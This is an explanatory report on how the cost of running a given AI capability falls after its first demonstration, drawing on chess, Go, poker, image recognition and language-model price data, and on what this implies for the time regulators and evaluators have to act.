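# How the cost of running an AI capability falls after it first appears, and what that means for oversight

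## What it means for an AI capability to be expensive or cheap to run

An AI capability is a level of performance on a defined task, such as answering 75% of the questions correctly on a given science test or beating a professional at a given board game. The first system to reach that level can be expensive to run, but the cost of the same performance then tends to fall. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, fell in less than 18 months from about 30 cents a question in early 2025 to 0.04 cents. Some writers on AI policy see an opportunity for the people responsible for oversight to study a capability and prepare for its spread while few people can afford it. Whether they are right depends partly on which cost is meant, since "cost"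 can refer to several quantities that do not always rise or fall together.

### Training, running and price

Developers train a language model by using large amounts of data to adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. They do most of this before release and can spread the cost over everyone who later uses the model. Running the trained model to get an answer is called inference, and it takes new computation every time.

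Whether building or running a system costs more per use depends on how often it is used. *GTA* (2026) describes a system for solving problems about networks that cost about $92 to build and costs 0.185 cents each time it runs. Spread over 10,000 uses, the building cost is 0.92 cents a use, about five times the running cost. Over 100,000 uses, it is 0.092 cents, half the running cost. For a large company, both costs are high. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, cites press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on the computation behind the services it sold.

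People who want to use a capability don't have to pay for training, as they would if they reproduced it from scratch. They can buy access from the developer or download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published. Their remaining cost is the cost of running the model, which is the subject from here on.

What a user pays for inference also differs from what the provider spends on it. Anthropic spent $2.7 billion running its models and had revenue of $4.5 billion, so about 60 cents of each dollar went on running them. That share can change without any change in the technology. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, points out that a price cut without better hardware or fuller use of it comes out of the provider's margin. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may also briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors arrive.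 Both effects distort the prices of open-weight models less, because any company with suitable chips can offer those models and undercut a high price. Price is the right figure for judging who can use a capability. The provider's own cost would be a better measure of how fast the technology improves, but outsiders rarely see it, and most of the historical record consists of prices.

Average spending per token is a third measure of cost. Fortune (2026), citing data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, reported that American businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and 68 cents by September. The share of their usage going to frontier models also fell, from about 53% in early August to 45% in September. Some of the drop in average price may therefore come from businesses choosing weaker models, so it doesn't measure how much cheaper any one capability became.

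### From the price of a token to the cost of a success

Language models take in and produce text in chunks called tokens, which are often parts of words. Providers quote a price per million tokens, with a lower rate for input than for output. Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input on its Opus model, and OpenAI six times as much on Sol and Luna, according to PitchBook. Output costs more because chips can process a whole prompt in one parallel pass, but they generate an answer one token at a time and have to read the entire model out of memory for each token. Among the models in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), the list price of a million output tokens ranged from $0.50 to $60 in September 2026.

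Each model family splits text into tokens differently, so a token is not a standard unit. *Switchcraft* (2026), a study of software that picks a model for each request, found that the small model Qwen-3.5-9B splits the same prompt into about twice as many tokens as OpenAI's GPT models do. Qwen's list price was lower than GPT-5-nano's, but its average request cost 29% more, partly because of the extra tokens and partly because it produced longer output.

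Output length affects cost most in reasoning models, which generate long intermediate working before the answer. Users often cannot see this working, but providers bill for it as output. In the runs that *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) examined, the working made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of generated tokens.

The useful quantity for a buyer is therefore the cost per task, meaning the cost of one attempt:

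cost per task = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price) + any charges for tools

*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the token part of this formula to compare eight reasoning models on nine sets of test questions. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 78% lower than GPT-5.2's, but it cost 22% more to run across all nine sets. On one competition mathematics problem that both models solved, GPT-5.2 generated about 1,000 tokens and Gemini 3 Flash about 12,000. In 21.8% of all pairwise comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more to run. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) reports that a later version of the study, with more comparisons, raised that share to about one in three.

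The cost of a task can vary even for a single model, because providers now offer an "effort" setting that controls how much the model reasons. According to *Exstill* (2026), raising the effort of one DeepSeek model from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight tests from 67.1% to 76.3%, using about 2.5 times as many output tokens. This is called inference scaling, which means getting better results from the same model by using more computation on each task. Higher effort does not always improve the result, however. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) looked only at tasks that a model solved at every setting, and found that the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6-sol on a set of software repairs, the average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Much of the increase came from input, because at high effort the model took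 about twice as many steps and had to process the growing record of its work at each step. Switching reasoning off could also raise the cost by adding steps. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6-luna needed about four times as many steps as at low effort and cost 4.58 times as much.

Attempts also fail, and users pay for the failures. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, proposed the measure that takes this into account. If one attempt costs C on average and succeeds with probability R, a user needs 1/R attempts on average to get a first success, so the expected cost of that success is

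cost per success = C / R

Erol and colleagues call this the cost-of-pass. For a model that never succeeds it is infinite, however cheap the attempts are.

In a hypothetical case, Model A costs a third as much per token as Model B, but it produces six times the output and fails more often.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million input tokens | $1 | $3 |
| Price per million output tokens | $4 | $12 |
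| Input tokens per attempt | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Output tokens per attempt | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost per task | $0.25 | $0.15 |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 50% | 75% |
| Cost per success | $0.50 | $0.20 |
| Output tokens per second | 200 | 50 |
| Time per task | 5 min | 3 min 20 s |

Measured by the token, A is three times cheaper. Measured by the success, it is two and a half times dearer.

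The formula for cost per success assumes that attempts are independent and that telling a success from a failure costs nothing. Checking is nearly free for a mathematics answer or a program that must pass a test, but for a legal memo or a laboratory protocol it may cost more than generating the attempt, and the true cost per success is then higher than C / R.

Average cost per correct answer can also mislead when models solve different numbers of problems. Moon gave 30 competition problems to two models, with one attempt at each problem. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28, at 2.5 cents per correct answer, and Claude Fable 5 solved all 30, at 21.6 cents. Terra was nearly nine times cheaper for the 28 problems it solved, but the average doesn't show what the other two would cost with Terra, which might solve them on a second attempt or never. A comparison of what a capability costs therefore has to hold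 the level of performance fixed.

Time per task, the wait from request to finished answer, is related to cost but separate from it, so a capability can be cheap to run but slow. In a simulation in *MLSYSIM* (2026), having a model work through eight reasoning steps instead of one multiplied the cost by eight but the time by only 6.5, because the delay for processing the prompt occurs only once. Users can also spend more money to save time. Someone in a hurry could run Model A twice in parallel, which costs $0.50 instead of $0.25 but gives a 75% chance of at least one success in the same five minutes.

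### Two curves

There are two ways to track the cost of running AI over time. The frontier cost is what it costs to run the most capable system of the day at its best setting, and it can rise from year to year. The fixed-performance cost is the lowest cost at which any available system reaches a chosen level of performance on a given date, and it falls over time.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) tracked the price of running AI models on tests of science, mathematics and programming, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a fixed score fell roughly five- to tenfold a year, while the price of running the record-holding model rose between threefold and eighteenfold a year. The second range is rough because only five to seven models per test held the record in the data, but it is fairly clear that the price rose.

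The cost of the best AI performance available can rise while the cost of any given level of performance falls. Suppose that a unit of inference becomes ten times cheaper, but setting the next record takes a hundred times as many units. The new record then costs ten times as much as the old one did, while matching the old one costs a tenth of what it did. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) illustrates the fall in cost with a software task that costs $50,000 when an AI system first manages it, $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. By then, a harder task might become possible for the first time at $500,000. The newest capability would cost ten times as much as the original task did at first, even though that task had become a hundred times cheaper.

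The fixed-performance cost cannot rise as long as old models stay on sale at their old prices, because new models only add to a buyer's options. Gundlach and colleagues did find a few price increases, generally where cheap hosts had dropped an ageing model. The frontier cost can rise or fall. It depends on how much computation developers and users are willing to spend for the best result, and a new record may come from a more efficient model or a more expensive one. The most expensive setting also does not always give the best result. On one set of 89 tasks, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at the next setting up, though with one run per task the difference could be chance.

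The term "frontier" can be misleading here. Erol and colleagues define the "frontier cost-of-pass" as the lowest cost of solving a given problem with any available model or, where that is cheaper, a human expert. Leaving the human aside, this is the cost of a fixed level of performance, not the cost of the most capable model.

The difference matters a great deal for policy. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets". A government that wants to follow the most advanced systems can concentrate on a few costly ones, but one that worries about a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, must deal with more and more potential users as the cost keeps falling after the first demonstration. Toner's chart shows training costs, but the distinction also applies to running costs.

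### The overseers and their argument

Three groups could make use of a period when a capability is expensive to run. Evaluators test what models can do and how they fail. They work for developers, universities, independent testing organisations and government institutes. Monitors watch how people use models already in service, and can block a request or close an account. Most work for the companies that sell access, since those companies handle the requests. Regulators set and enforce rules for developers and users.

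*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents an early version of the argument that high costs give developers and governments time to respond to new capabilities. The paper is about training costs. As computation becomes cheaper and methods improve, a given performance requires less investment (the access effect), and a given investment yields more performance (the performance effect). The largest investors therefore tend to reach new capabilities, including dangerous ones, before others do. Pilz and colleagues call the interval before a capability spreads a "critical period", in which developers should evaluate the risks of wider access and share what they learn, and governments can prepare or intervene. Toner's "adaptation buffer" is a similar idea, a period for building defences before a capability becomes widely available.

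Carried over from training to running, the argument has four premises:

1. New capabilities start expensive. When a system first reaches a given level of performance, running it at that level takes a lot of money, a lot of time, or both.
2. Cost limits use. As long as the capability is expensive, few people can use it, or they can use it only on a small scale.
3. Cost falls slowly enough. The capability stays out of wide reach for at least as long as evaluation, monitoring and rule-making take.
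4. Overseers notice and act in time. They learn of the capability while it is still expensive, recognise its importance, and finish what they need to do before it spreads.

If all four are true of a capability, its high initial cost gives overseers time that they would not otherwise have had.

The third and fourth premises involve two different lengths of time. The expensive interval runs from the first demonstration of a capability to the date when a specified kind of user can afford and obtain it. The definition has to specify the kind of user because a sum that stops a student may be trivial to a bank or an intelligence service. The oversight window is the part of that interval in which an overseer knows of the capability and can still act before it spreads. Suppose a capability stays beyond the means of a small criminal group for 18 months after the first demonstration, and evaluators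 discover it six months into that period. The window is then 12 months, so a rule that takes 14 months to write and enforce would take effect two months too late.

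## Games and image recognition: how costs fell after the first success

Nobody yet knows how long the newest capabilities of language models will stay expensive, but chess, Go, poker and image recognition have longer records. In each, a system first reached a famous level of performance on costly hardware and later systems reached it with much less, so we can measure how long the change took. Most of these records count chips or arithmetic operations rather than dollars, and some of the best-known figures describe the cost of training a system, which can change quite differently from the cost of running it.

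### Chess: from a supercomputer to a phone

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those. It scores each position where it stops, then works backwards to find the move with the best outcome it can force. Its strength depends on how many positions it examines, how well it chooses which lines to follow (the search) and how accurate the scores are (the evaluation). Faster chips increase only the number of positions, so improvements in search and evaluation have to come from programmers.

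IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 in May 1997. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes the system as a 30-processor supercomputer controlling 480 chips built only to play chess. One processor searched the first few moves, all 30 carried the search further, and the chips finished the last few levels. In its longer searches during the match, the system averaged 126 million positions a second. *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999) gives a rounder figure of 200 million. Hsu, who designed the chips, estimates that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do a chip's work on one position. At 200 million positions a second, that makes Deep Blue equivalent to a general-purpose computer running up to about eight trillion instructions a second.

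It is hard to say how much of this machine the victory required. In conference slides, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu notes that the chips used an old manufacturing process and that nobody had optimised the design for speed. More work on the software could have made the system two to four times faster, but the team worked on chess knowledge instead. Deep Blue Jr., a single workstation with some of the same chips, scored better than three to one against the grandmasters who worked on the project, which Hsu puts at the level of the world's top ten players. The opponents were colleagues, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that about a thirtieth of the machine could play at not far below champion level in the same year. The match is also an imperfect benchmark. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* points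 out that winning it does not make Deep Blue the stronger player overall, and Hsu says much the same about a sample of six games.

Hsu expected that a new consumer chip could let a desktop machine beat the champion as early as 2000. The win came later, on ordinary processors. FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006) records that Kramnik lost 4–2 to a commercial program in a match that ended on 5 December 2006. A photograph in ChessBase's *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)* shows the program running on a single server at 9.5 million positions a second, about a thirteenth of Deep Blue's average. The move from a special-purpose supercomputer to a conventional server therefore took about nine and a half years.

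Phones followed within three years. In August 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on an HTC phone with a 528 MHz processor, won nine games and drew one at a tournament in Buenos Aires (HIARCS, *Mercosur Cup 2009*). ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009) puts the result at 2,938 on the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about three points out of four. Kasparov's rating in 1997 was a little over 2,800. The previous version of the program sold for €49.99.

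Both companies had a product to sell, and the phone's opponents were well below championship level. The one game that ChessBase prints is against a grandmaster rated 2,522. A rating calculated from a nearly perfect score over ten games is also imprecise. Still, the phone clearly played at grandmaster strength in 2009, and probably at champion strength.

### How much of the fall in chess was due to chips

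Running a modern program at the speed of an old computer can help separate the effect of better programming from that of faster chips. Hippke (2020), in *measuring hardware overhang*, did this with Stockfish 8, a program from 2016. Hippke had it play against versions of itself that could examine fewer positions, measured how much each cut lowered its rating, and matched the position counts to the speeds of old processors. Hippke first found that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a 486 PC from 1994. A second version, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), used measured Stockfish speeds instead of general processor ratings and moved the date to 1997. Actual PC programs reached that level in about 2006.

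The revised date may be too cautious. Hippke lists a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 that runs Stockfish at 6,200 positions a second, or about 140,000 positions in the 22.5 seconds a move that Hippke uses as a baseline. In the same post, Stockfish 8 reaches 2,977 Elo with 137,000 positions a move. But nobody ran these games on the old machines, which had far less memory than the test allowed. Hippke also allows an error of "a factor of a few" in matching speeds to years before 2000.

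Whichever date is right, home computers of 1997 could apparently have played chess at the champion's level with the right program. Programs can be copied, so if somebody had written Stockfish that year, champion-level play would have stayed expensive for almost no time, whatever chips cost.

Faster chips alone would have taken much longer than nine years to bring Deep Blue's level of play to a PC. The AMD Ryzen 1800, a 2017 desktop processor that Hippke cites, is rated at about 305 billion instructions a second. Twenty years after the match, imitating Deep Blue instruction for instruction would still have taken about 26 of these processors. The true number may be lower, since Hsu's 40,000 instructions per position is an upper figure. But PC programs succeeded in 2006 because they did not have to do the same work.

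Much of the saving came from examining fewer positions. Campbell and colleagues had seen research on pruning, in which a program abandons unpromising lines early, but did not find it convincing enough to build into Deep Blue's chips. Deep Blue examined every line to a minimum depth to guard against simple errors, and searched roughly 20 to 40 billion positions in three minutes. Stockfish 8 reaches 2,802 Elo with 68,000 positions a move, so Deep Blue examined more than a hundred thousand times as many for a broadly similar standard of play. The two systems count positions slightly differently, and ratings from computer tournaments don't match human ones exactly, but neither difference is nearly large enough to explain the gap.

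However, newer methods are not always more efficient on old machines. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, which evaluates positions with a neural network, needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 Elo on a 200 MHz Pentium.

In estimates that cover longer periods, hardware accounts for more of the progress. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) cites an analysis by Adamczewski that found hardware about twice as important as software in the history of computer chess. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that gains from better algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware, across fields that included chess and Go, so software accounted for between a third and a half of the total. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) explains that the method for the two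 games was to take published estimates of how much a doubling of computer speed adds to a program's rating, and to attribute all remaining improvement to software. Any error in those speed estimates therefore causes an error in the software share.

Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* tested the recent fall in costs directly by comparing Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older program needed 32 times as much computation to play as well as the newer one. Over the same eight years, good home processors in a similar price range became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. Multiplying the two gains makes a given standard of play 256 times cheaper, equivalent to the cost halving every year. Hippke attributes 50% to 70% of the gain in rating to software. The range is wide because rating gaps between versions of the same program are larger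 when they play each other than when they play a varied field. All the games were very fast, 30 seconds or less, so the split between software and hardware could differ at tournament speed.

These shares disagree partly because the share due to chips depends on the level of play, since extra speed helps less as a program gets stronger. In Hippke's figures for Stockfish 8, going from 4,300 to 8,500 positions a move adds 335 Elo points, while going from 8.7 million to 17.5 million adds 14. Near the top, a faster chip hardly helps, so nearly all further progress has to come from programming.

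### Go and poker

At the end of the 1990s, Hsu thought that Go might remain too hard for computers for a long time. A player has far more possible moves than in chess, and it is harder to tell who is ahead. DeepMind's AlphaGo dealt with both problems by using neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions. The version that beat the European champion in October 2015 ran across many machines with 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors (GPUs), according to DeepMind's 2016 paper. For the March 2016 match in which AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, DeepMind used 48 of Google's specialised AI chips, called TPUs. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published 19 months later, in October 2017, beat the Lee Sedol version by 100 games to none while running on one machine with four TPUs, a twelfth as many.

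As with Deep Blue, the first success used more hardware than that level of play strictly needed. DeepMind had also tested a version of the 2015 system on a single machine with eight GPUs. The distributed version used 22 times as many GPUs and won 77% of the games against it, a lead of about 200 Elo points. A developer playing one historic match has good reason to pay for that margin.

Free programs soon reached the same level. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's open reconstruction of DeepMind's methods, won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals in 2018, using a single data-centre GPU. KataGo, an open-source program from 2019, runs on one graphics card in a home computer. Hobbyists could therefore download and run a superhuman Go program two to three years after Lee Sedol's defeat, whereas the equivalent step in chess took nine years or more. Go programs ran on chips that already had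 a mass market among gamers and, by then, AI researchers, while Deep Blue's chips had no use beyond chess.

Those figures all concern running the programs. For training, Hernandez and Brown estimate that AlphaZero, DeepMind's next system, matched AlphaGo Zero about a year later with an eighth of the computation. They base this on a 4.4-fold reduction in total training computation and on AlphaZero passing AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps. They also estimate a fivefold reduction in computation over two months for OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2, which OpenAI retrained from scratch. Part of the original computation had gone to adapting the system to changes in the game during training. Hernandez and Brown warn against comparing either rate with long-run trends, since each reflects one research group improving its own recent work.

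Poker players cannot see each other's cards, so a program has to plan for all the hands an opponent might hold. Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in January 2017. It used about 100 processors during play, after millions of processor-hours of preparation on a supercomputer. In July 2019, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, who had also worked on Libratus, published Pluribus, which beat professionals at the six-player game using two processors. Its preparation took 12,400 processor-hours, worth about $144 at cloud prices, according to their paper. The main saving came from a shorter search. Libratus searched to the end of a hand, while Pluribus searched only a few moves ahead and assumed that each opponent would then choose among a handful of ways to continue.

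Two-player and six-player poker are different tasks, so the drop from 100 processors to two is not strictly a fall in the cost of one capability. If six-player poker is harder, as is generally thought, the drop understates the progress. Poker also shows why the definition of the expensive interval covers obtaining a capability as well as affording it. The developers of Pluribus described their method but did not release the program, partly out of concern for online poker. Anyone else who wanted such a program had to build it, even though a home computer was nearly powerful enough to run it.

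### Image recognition: training

The usual test in image recognition is ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet did so much better on it than earlier methods that it set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. Researchers have used its accuracy as a fixed reference point ever since.

Hernandez and Brown measured how much computation it takes to train a network to include the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of images. They trained designs published after AlexNet, noted when each first reached that accuracy, and multiplied the operations per image by the number of images processed up to that point. By 2019 the best design, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, which means the computation required had halved every 16 months. Over the same period Moore's law,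 the long-run trend in chip density, would have given an 11-fold improvement.

The figure of 44 is sensitive to how the networks were trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and stopping there would have cut the figure to 30. Hernandez and Brown also trained all the newer designs with a smoother schedule for adjusting the networks, which often improved the measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

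Erdil and Besiroglu took another route. They collected the published accuracy, training computation and data of more than a hundred networks and fitted a statistical model in which accuracy rises with computation, with data, and with the calendar year, which stands for better algorithms. The time in which better algorithms halve the computation for a given accuracy is then

halving time = ln 2 × (effect of computation) / (effect of one year)

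where the effect of computation is the gain from each unit of its logarithm. With their central estimates of 0.154 and 0.159, this comes to about eight months. Repeating the fit on resampled data gives an average of nine, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. That interval is very wide. Nine months means that the required computation falls 2.5-fold a year, but the ends of the interval correspond to tenfold and 1.4-fold. The 16 months of Hernandez and Brown lies comfortably inside it.

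Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons why their central estimate shows faster progress than Hernandez and Brown's. First, AlexNet's accuracy is a low target, and progress looks slower at low targets because older designs can reach them with a moderate increase in computation. Second, Hernandez and Brown retrained old networks with modern software, so the old networks benefited from years of software improvements. The first reason cannot explain much of the gap. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimated halving time ranges from 7.7 months at 60% accuracy on the first guess to less than one month at 88%. The 60% target is close to AlexNet's level, and 7.7 months is half the halving time that Hernandez and Brown found.

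The very short halving time at 88% accuracy has the same cause as the changing shares in chess. Early designs might never reach that accuracy with any amount of computation, so comparing later designs with them gives an almost unlimited improvement. Researchers have since lost interest in ImageNet, but the rate of efficiency progress is still uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) still uses Erdil and Besiroglu's work, along with later estimates for language models, and finds that sources on this rate differ by an order of magnitude.

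Training costs in dollars fell faster than the operation counts. Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed for 93% accuracy by the five-guess measure fell tenfold over four years. In a public competition to train a network to the same accuracy at the lowest cost, the price fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, within a year. By 2021 it was $5, according to Pilz and colleagues. Better chips and cheaper cloud services account for part of the difference. So does fuller use of the chips, which had received little attention before the competition.

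### Image recognition: running

Using an image classifier has different computing requirements from training one. AlexNet had 60 million parameters. *Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes how networks of this kind ran well on powerful GPUs in data centres but were too demanding for small devices with little computing capacity or power.

Hernandez and Brown looked only briefly at the computation needed to run a trained network. They report that a design called ShuffleNet matched AlexNet's accuracy in 2017 with 18 times less computation per image, which means the computation needed halved about every 15 months. EfficientNet-b0 matched the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 network, with a tenth of the computation three and a half years later. These rates are close to the rate for training, but each is based on one pair of networks.

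The figure of 18 appears to come from a smaller version of ShuffleNet, which its designers found matched AlexNet while taking about 0.04 billion operations to classify an image. Their appendix lists 0.77 billion operations for AlexNet and 0.14 billion for the standard ShuffleNet, which is only 5.5 times fewer, but the standard ShuffleNet is also considerably more accurate than AlexNet. On a phone processor, ShuffleNet's designers measured the smaller version as about 13 times faster than AlexNet, rather than 18, because some of a network's running time goes on moving data.

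A design that takes less computation to train can take more to run. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 2 billion operations per image, 2.6 times as many as AlexNet. Training it to AlexNet's accuracy still took 4.3 times less computation, because it needed only eight passes through the data and AlexNet needed 90. The small ShuffleNets took less computation to run than EfficientNet-b0 but about twice as much to train. Most of the literature on image recognition tracks how training costs fell, which is therefore an unreliable guide to when a capability becomes cheap to use.

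Meanwhile, the networks that set new records needed more computation. VGG-11, from 2014, took about 8 billion operations per image, ten times as many as AlexNet, and ResNet-50 took five times as many as AlexNet. Language-model prices show the same split between frontier models and models at a fixed level of performance.

If the number of operations needed to match AlexNet's accuracy halved every 15 months, and computation per dollar doubled every two years, as Pilz and colleagues report for AI chips, then the cost of classifying an image at that accuracy fell about 2.5-fold a year. That is a little faster than the recent rate in chess and much slower than the five- to tenfold annual fall for language models.

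### How far the intervals can be compared

The first systems in these records were research demonstrations. IBM and DeepMind wanted to win public matches and had no customers paying for each move, so some of the later fall in cost came from removing spare capacity that a commercial product might never have had. Deep Blue also needed its hardware because it had only three minutes for a move. A server with a thirteenth of the speed could have examined as many positions in 40 minutes, so a user willing to wait could have run the same search much sooner than the match dates suggest.

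The sample also consists of famous successes. Hernandez and Brown say that all their tasks had attracted heavy investment and shown large progress, and Grace considered her own estimates optimistic for similar reasons. Nobody has plotted costs for the many tasks where an expensive first system was never followed by a cheap one. Starting each curve at the first success creates a bias in the other direction, because it leaves out the large savings that AlexNet and AlphaGo themselves made over what earlier methods would have needed for the same results.

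Cheap versions of these systems did little harm, which is their most important difference from dangerous capabilities for oversight. A strong chess program on a phone made cheating easier, but no government had reason to delay it, and hobbyists could improve and share such programs openly. A dangerous capability might spread more slowly because developers kept their methods secret, or faster because more people were willing to pay for it. The history of games and image recognition doesn't show which effect would be larger.

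The table covers running costs only. The later systems are well-documented examples, and others may have reached the same level earlier.

| Capability | First success | Later system | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: beating the world champion | Deep Blue, 1997: 480 chess chips and 30 processors | Deep Fritz, 2006: one server | 9.5 |
| Chess: about the champion's rating | Deep Blue, 1997 | Pocket Fritz 4, 2009: a phone (against weaker opponents) | 12 |
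| Go: beating a leading professional | AlphaGo, 2016: 48 TPUs | AlphaGo Zero, 2017: 4 TPUs | 1.6 |
| Go: the same, with a free program | AlphaGo, 2016 | ELF OpenGo, 2018: one GPU | 2 |
| Poker: beating professionals | Libratus, 2017: about 100 processors (two players) | Pluribus, 2019: 2 processors (six players, program not released) | 2.5 |
| Images: AlexNet's accuracy | AlexNet, 2012: 0.77 billion operations an image | Small ShuffleNet, 2017: about 0.04 billion, on a phone | 5 |

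## Language models: how fast the price of a fixed level of performance falls

Published estimates of how fast language models get cheaper range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, though researchers used much the same public records of prices and test scores. Some tracked the price of a token, and others the cost of a whole test. Some looked for the cheapest model at a given level of performance, while others averaged over the market. They also tracked levels that models had first reached at different times, and a newly reached level gets cheaper much faster than an old one.

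### Finding the cheapest model at each date

Most of the estimates come from the threshold method, which has three steps:

1. Choose a test and a score, for example 33% on GPQA Diamond.
2. Go through the models in order of release, and keep each one that reaches the score at a lower price than every earlier model that reached it.
3. Plot the logarithm of those prices against time and fit a straight line. A constant percentage fall is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the slope gives the annual rate.

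Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), by Ben Cottier and three colleagues, applied this method to six tests. It used the average price per million tokens, weighted three parts input to one part output. GPT-4 reached 33% on GPQA Diamond in March 2023, and five models then reached that level at lower prices, one after another.

| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 33% | Price per million tokens |
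|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi-4 | $0.12 |

The fitted line shows the price falling 40-fold a year, while comparing only the first and last prices gives about 26-fold a year. Neither rate describes the path well, because the price fell almost 300-fold in 14 months and then hardly changed for the next seven.

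Cottier and colleagues added a new threshold each time a model beat all earlier models on a test. The price of reaching these thresholds fell at rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The highest rate is for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, where the price fell from $7.50 to $0.12 between May and December 2024. That is a 62-fold fall in seven months, and the 900-fold rate is an extrapolation of the fitted trend to a full year. The fit uses only four models, the last of which, Microsoft's Phi-4, was 18 times cheaper than the one before. The slowest rate, for matching an early GPT-3.5 Turbo on a programming test, covers 18 months. Cottier and colleagues caution that the fastest falls were recent and might not persist.

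### Counting the tokens as well

The price per token doesn't reflect changes in how many tokens models use, so Cottier and colleagues left out reasoning models. For six of their trends, they also checked how fast the cost of running the whole test fell, and found rates similar to those for the price per token. The two differed most in a trend where the price per token fell 400-fold a year and the cost of the test fell 200-fold.

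Gundlach and colleagues included reasoning models. They multiplied the tokens that each model used on a test by the lowest price on offer at the time, and dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. For each test, they then fitted one equation to all the remaining models:

ln(cost of the test) = a + b × logit(score) + c × (time in years)

The logit, ln(score / (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 90% to 95% counts as much as going from 50% to 68%. The coefficient c is the yearly change in the logarithm of the cost of reaching a given score. If c is negative, the cost falls by a factor of e^(−c) each year.

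| Test | Annual fall, April 2024 to November 2025 | 90% interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 13 |

The five- to tenfold annual fall mentioned earlier comes from these results. The data on software repairs are too thin to rule out a factor below 1, which would mean that the cost rose.

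They give three reasons why their figures are lower than Epoch AI's. They count the extra tokens that reasoning models use. Their data begin about a year later, so they miss what may have been an unusually rapid start. They also have nearly ten times as many models per test. The first and third reasons are convincing. The second is doubtful because Cottier and colleagues found that prices fell faster later on. When they dropped all data from before January 2024, their median rate rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year.

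The choice of performance levels probably affects the estimated rate too. Cottier and colleagues started each series when a model set a new record, so they tracked every level from when it was new. Gundlach and colleagues used an equation that gives a single rate for old and new levels together. When they split the GPQA Diamond data by score, the cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. They also quote two rates from Erol and colleagues, 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

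### Thirteenfold a year on average, and faster at first

*The plunging price of thought* (2026), by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, is the full Epoch AI report that Roodman and Bye summarise. It extends the threshold method to the settings of each model, because inference scaling lets a single reasoning model offer several combinations of cost and score. Emberson and Roodman searched across models, reasoning settings and token limits for the cheapest combination that reached a given score on each of five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill.

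From 2023, the cost of achieving a given score fell by an average of 47% a quarter, which compounds to about a 13-fold fall each year. Roodman and Bye report that costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year for puzzles based on games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. Rougher evidence suggests that the overall average rate goes back to November 2021, when OpenAI made GPT-3 generally available.

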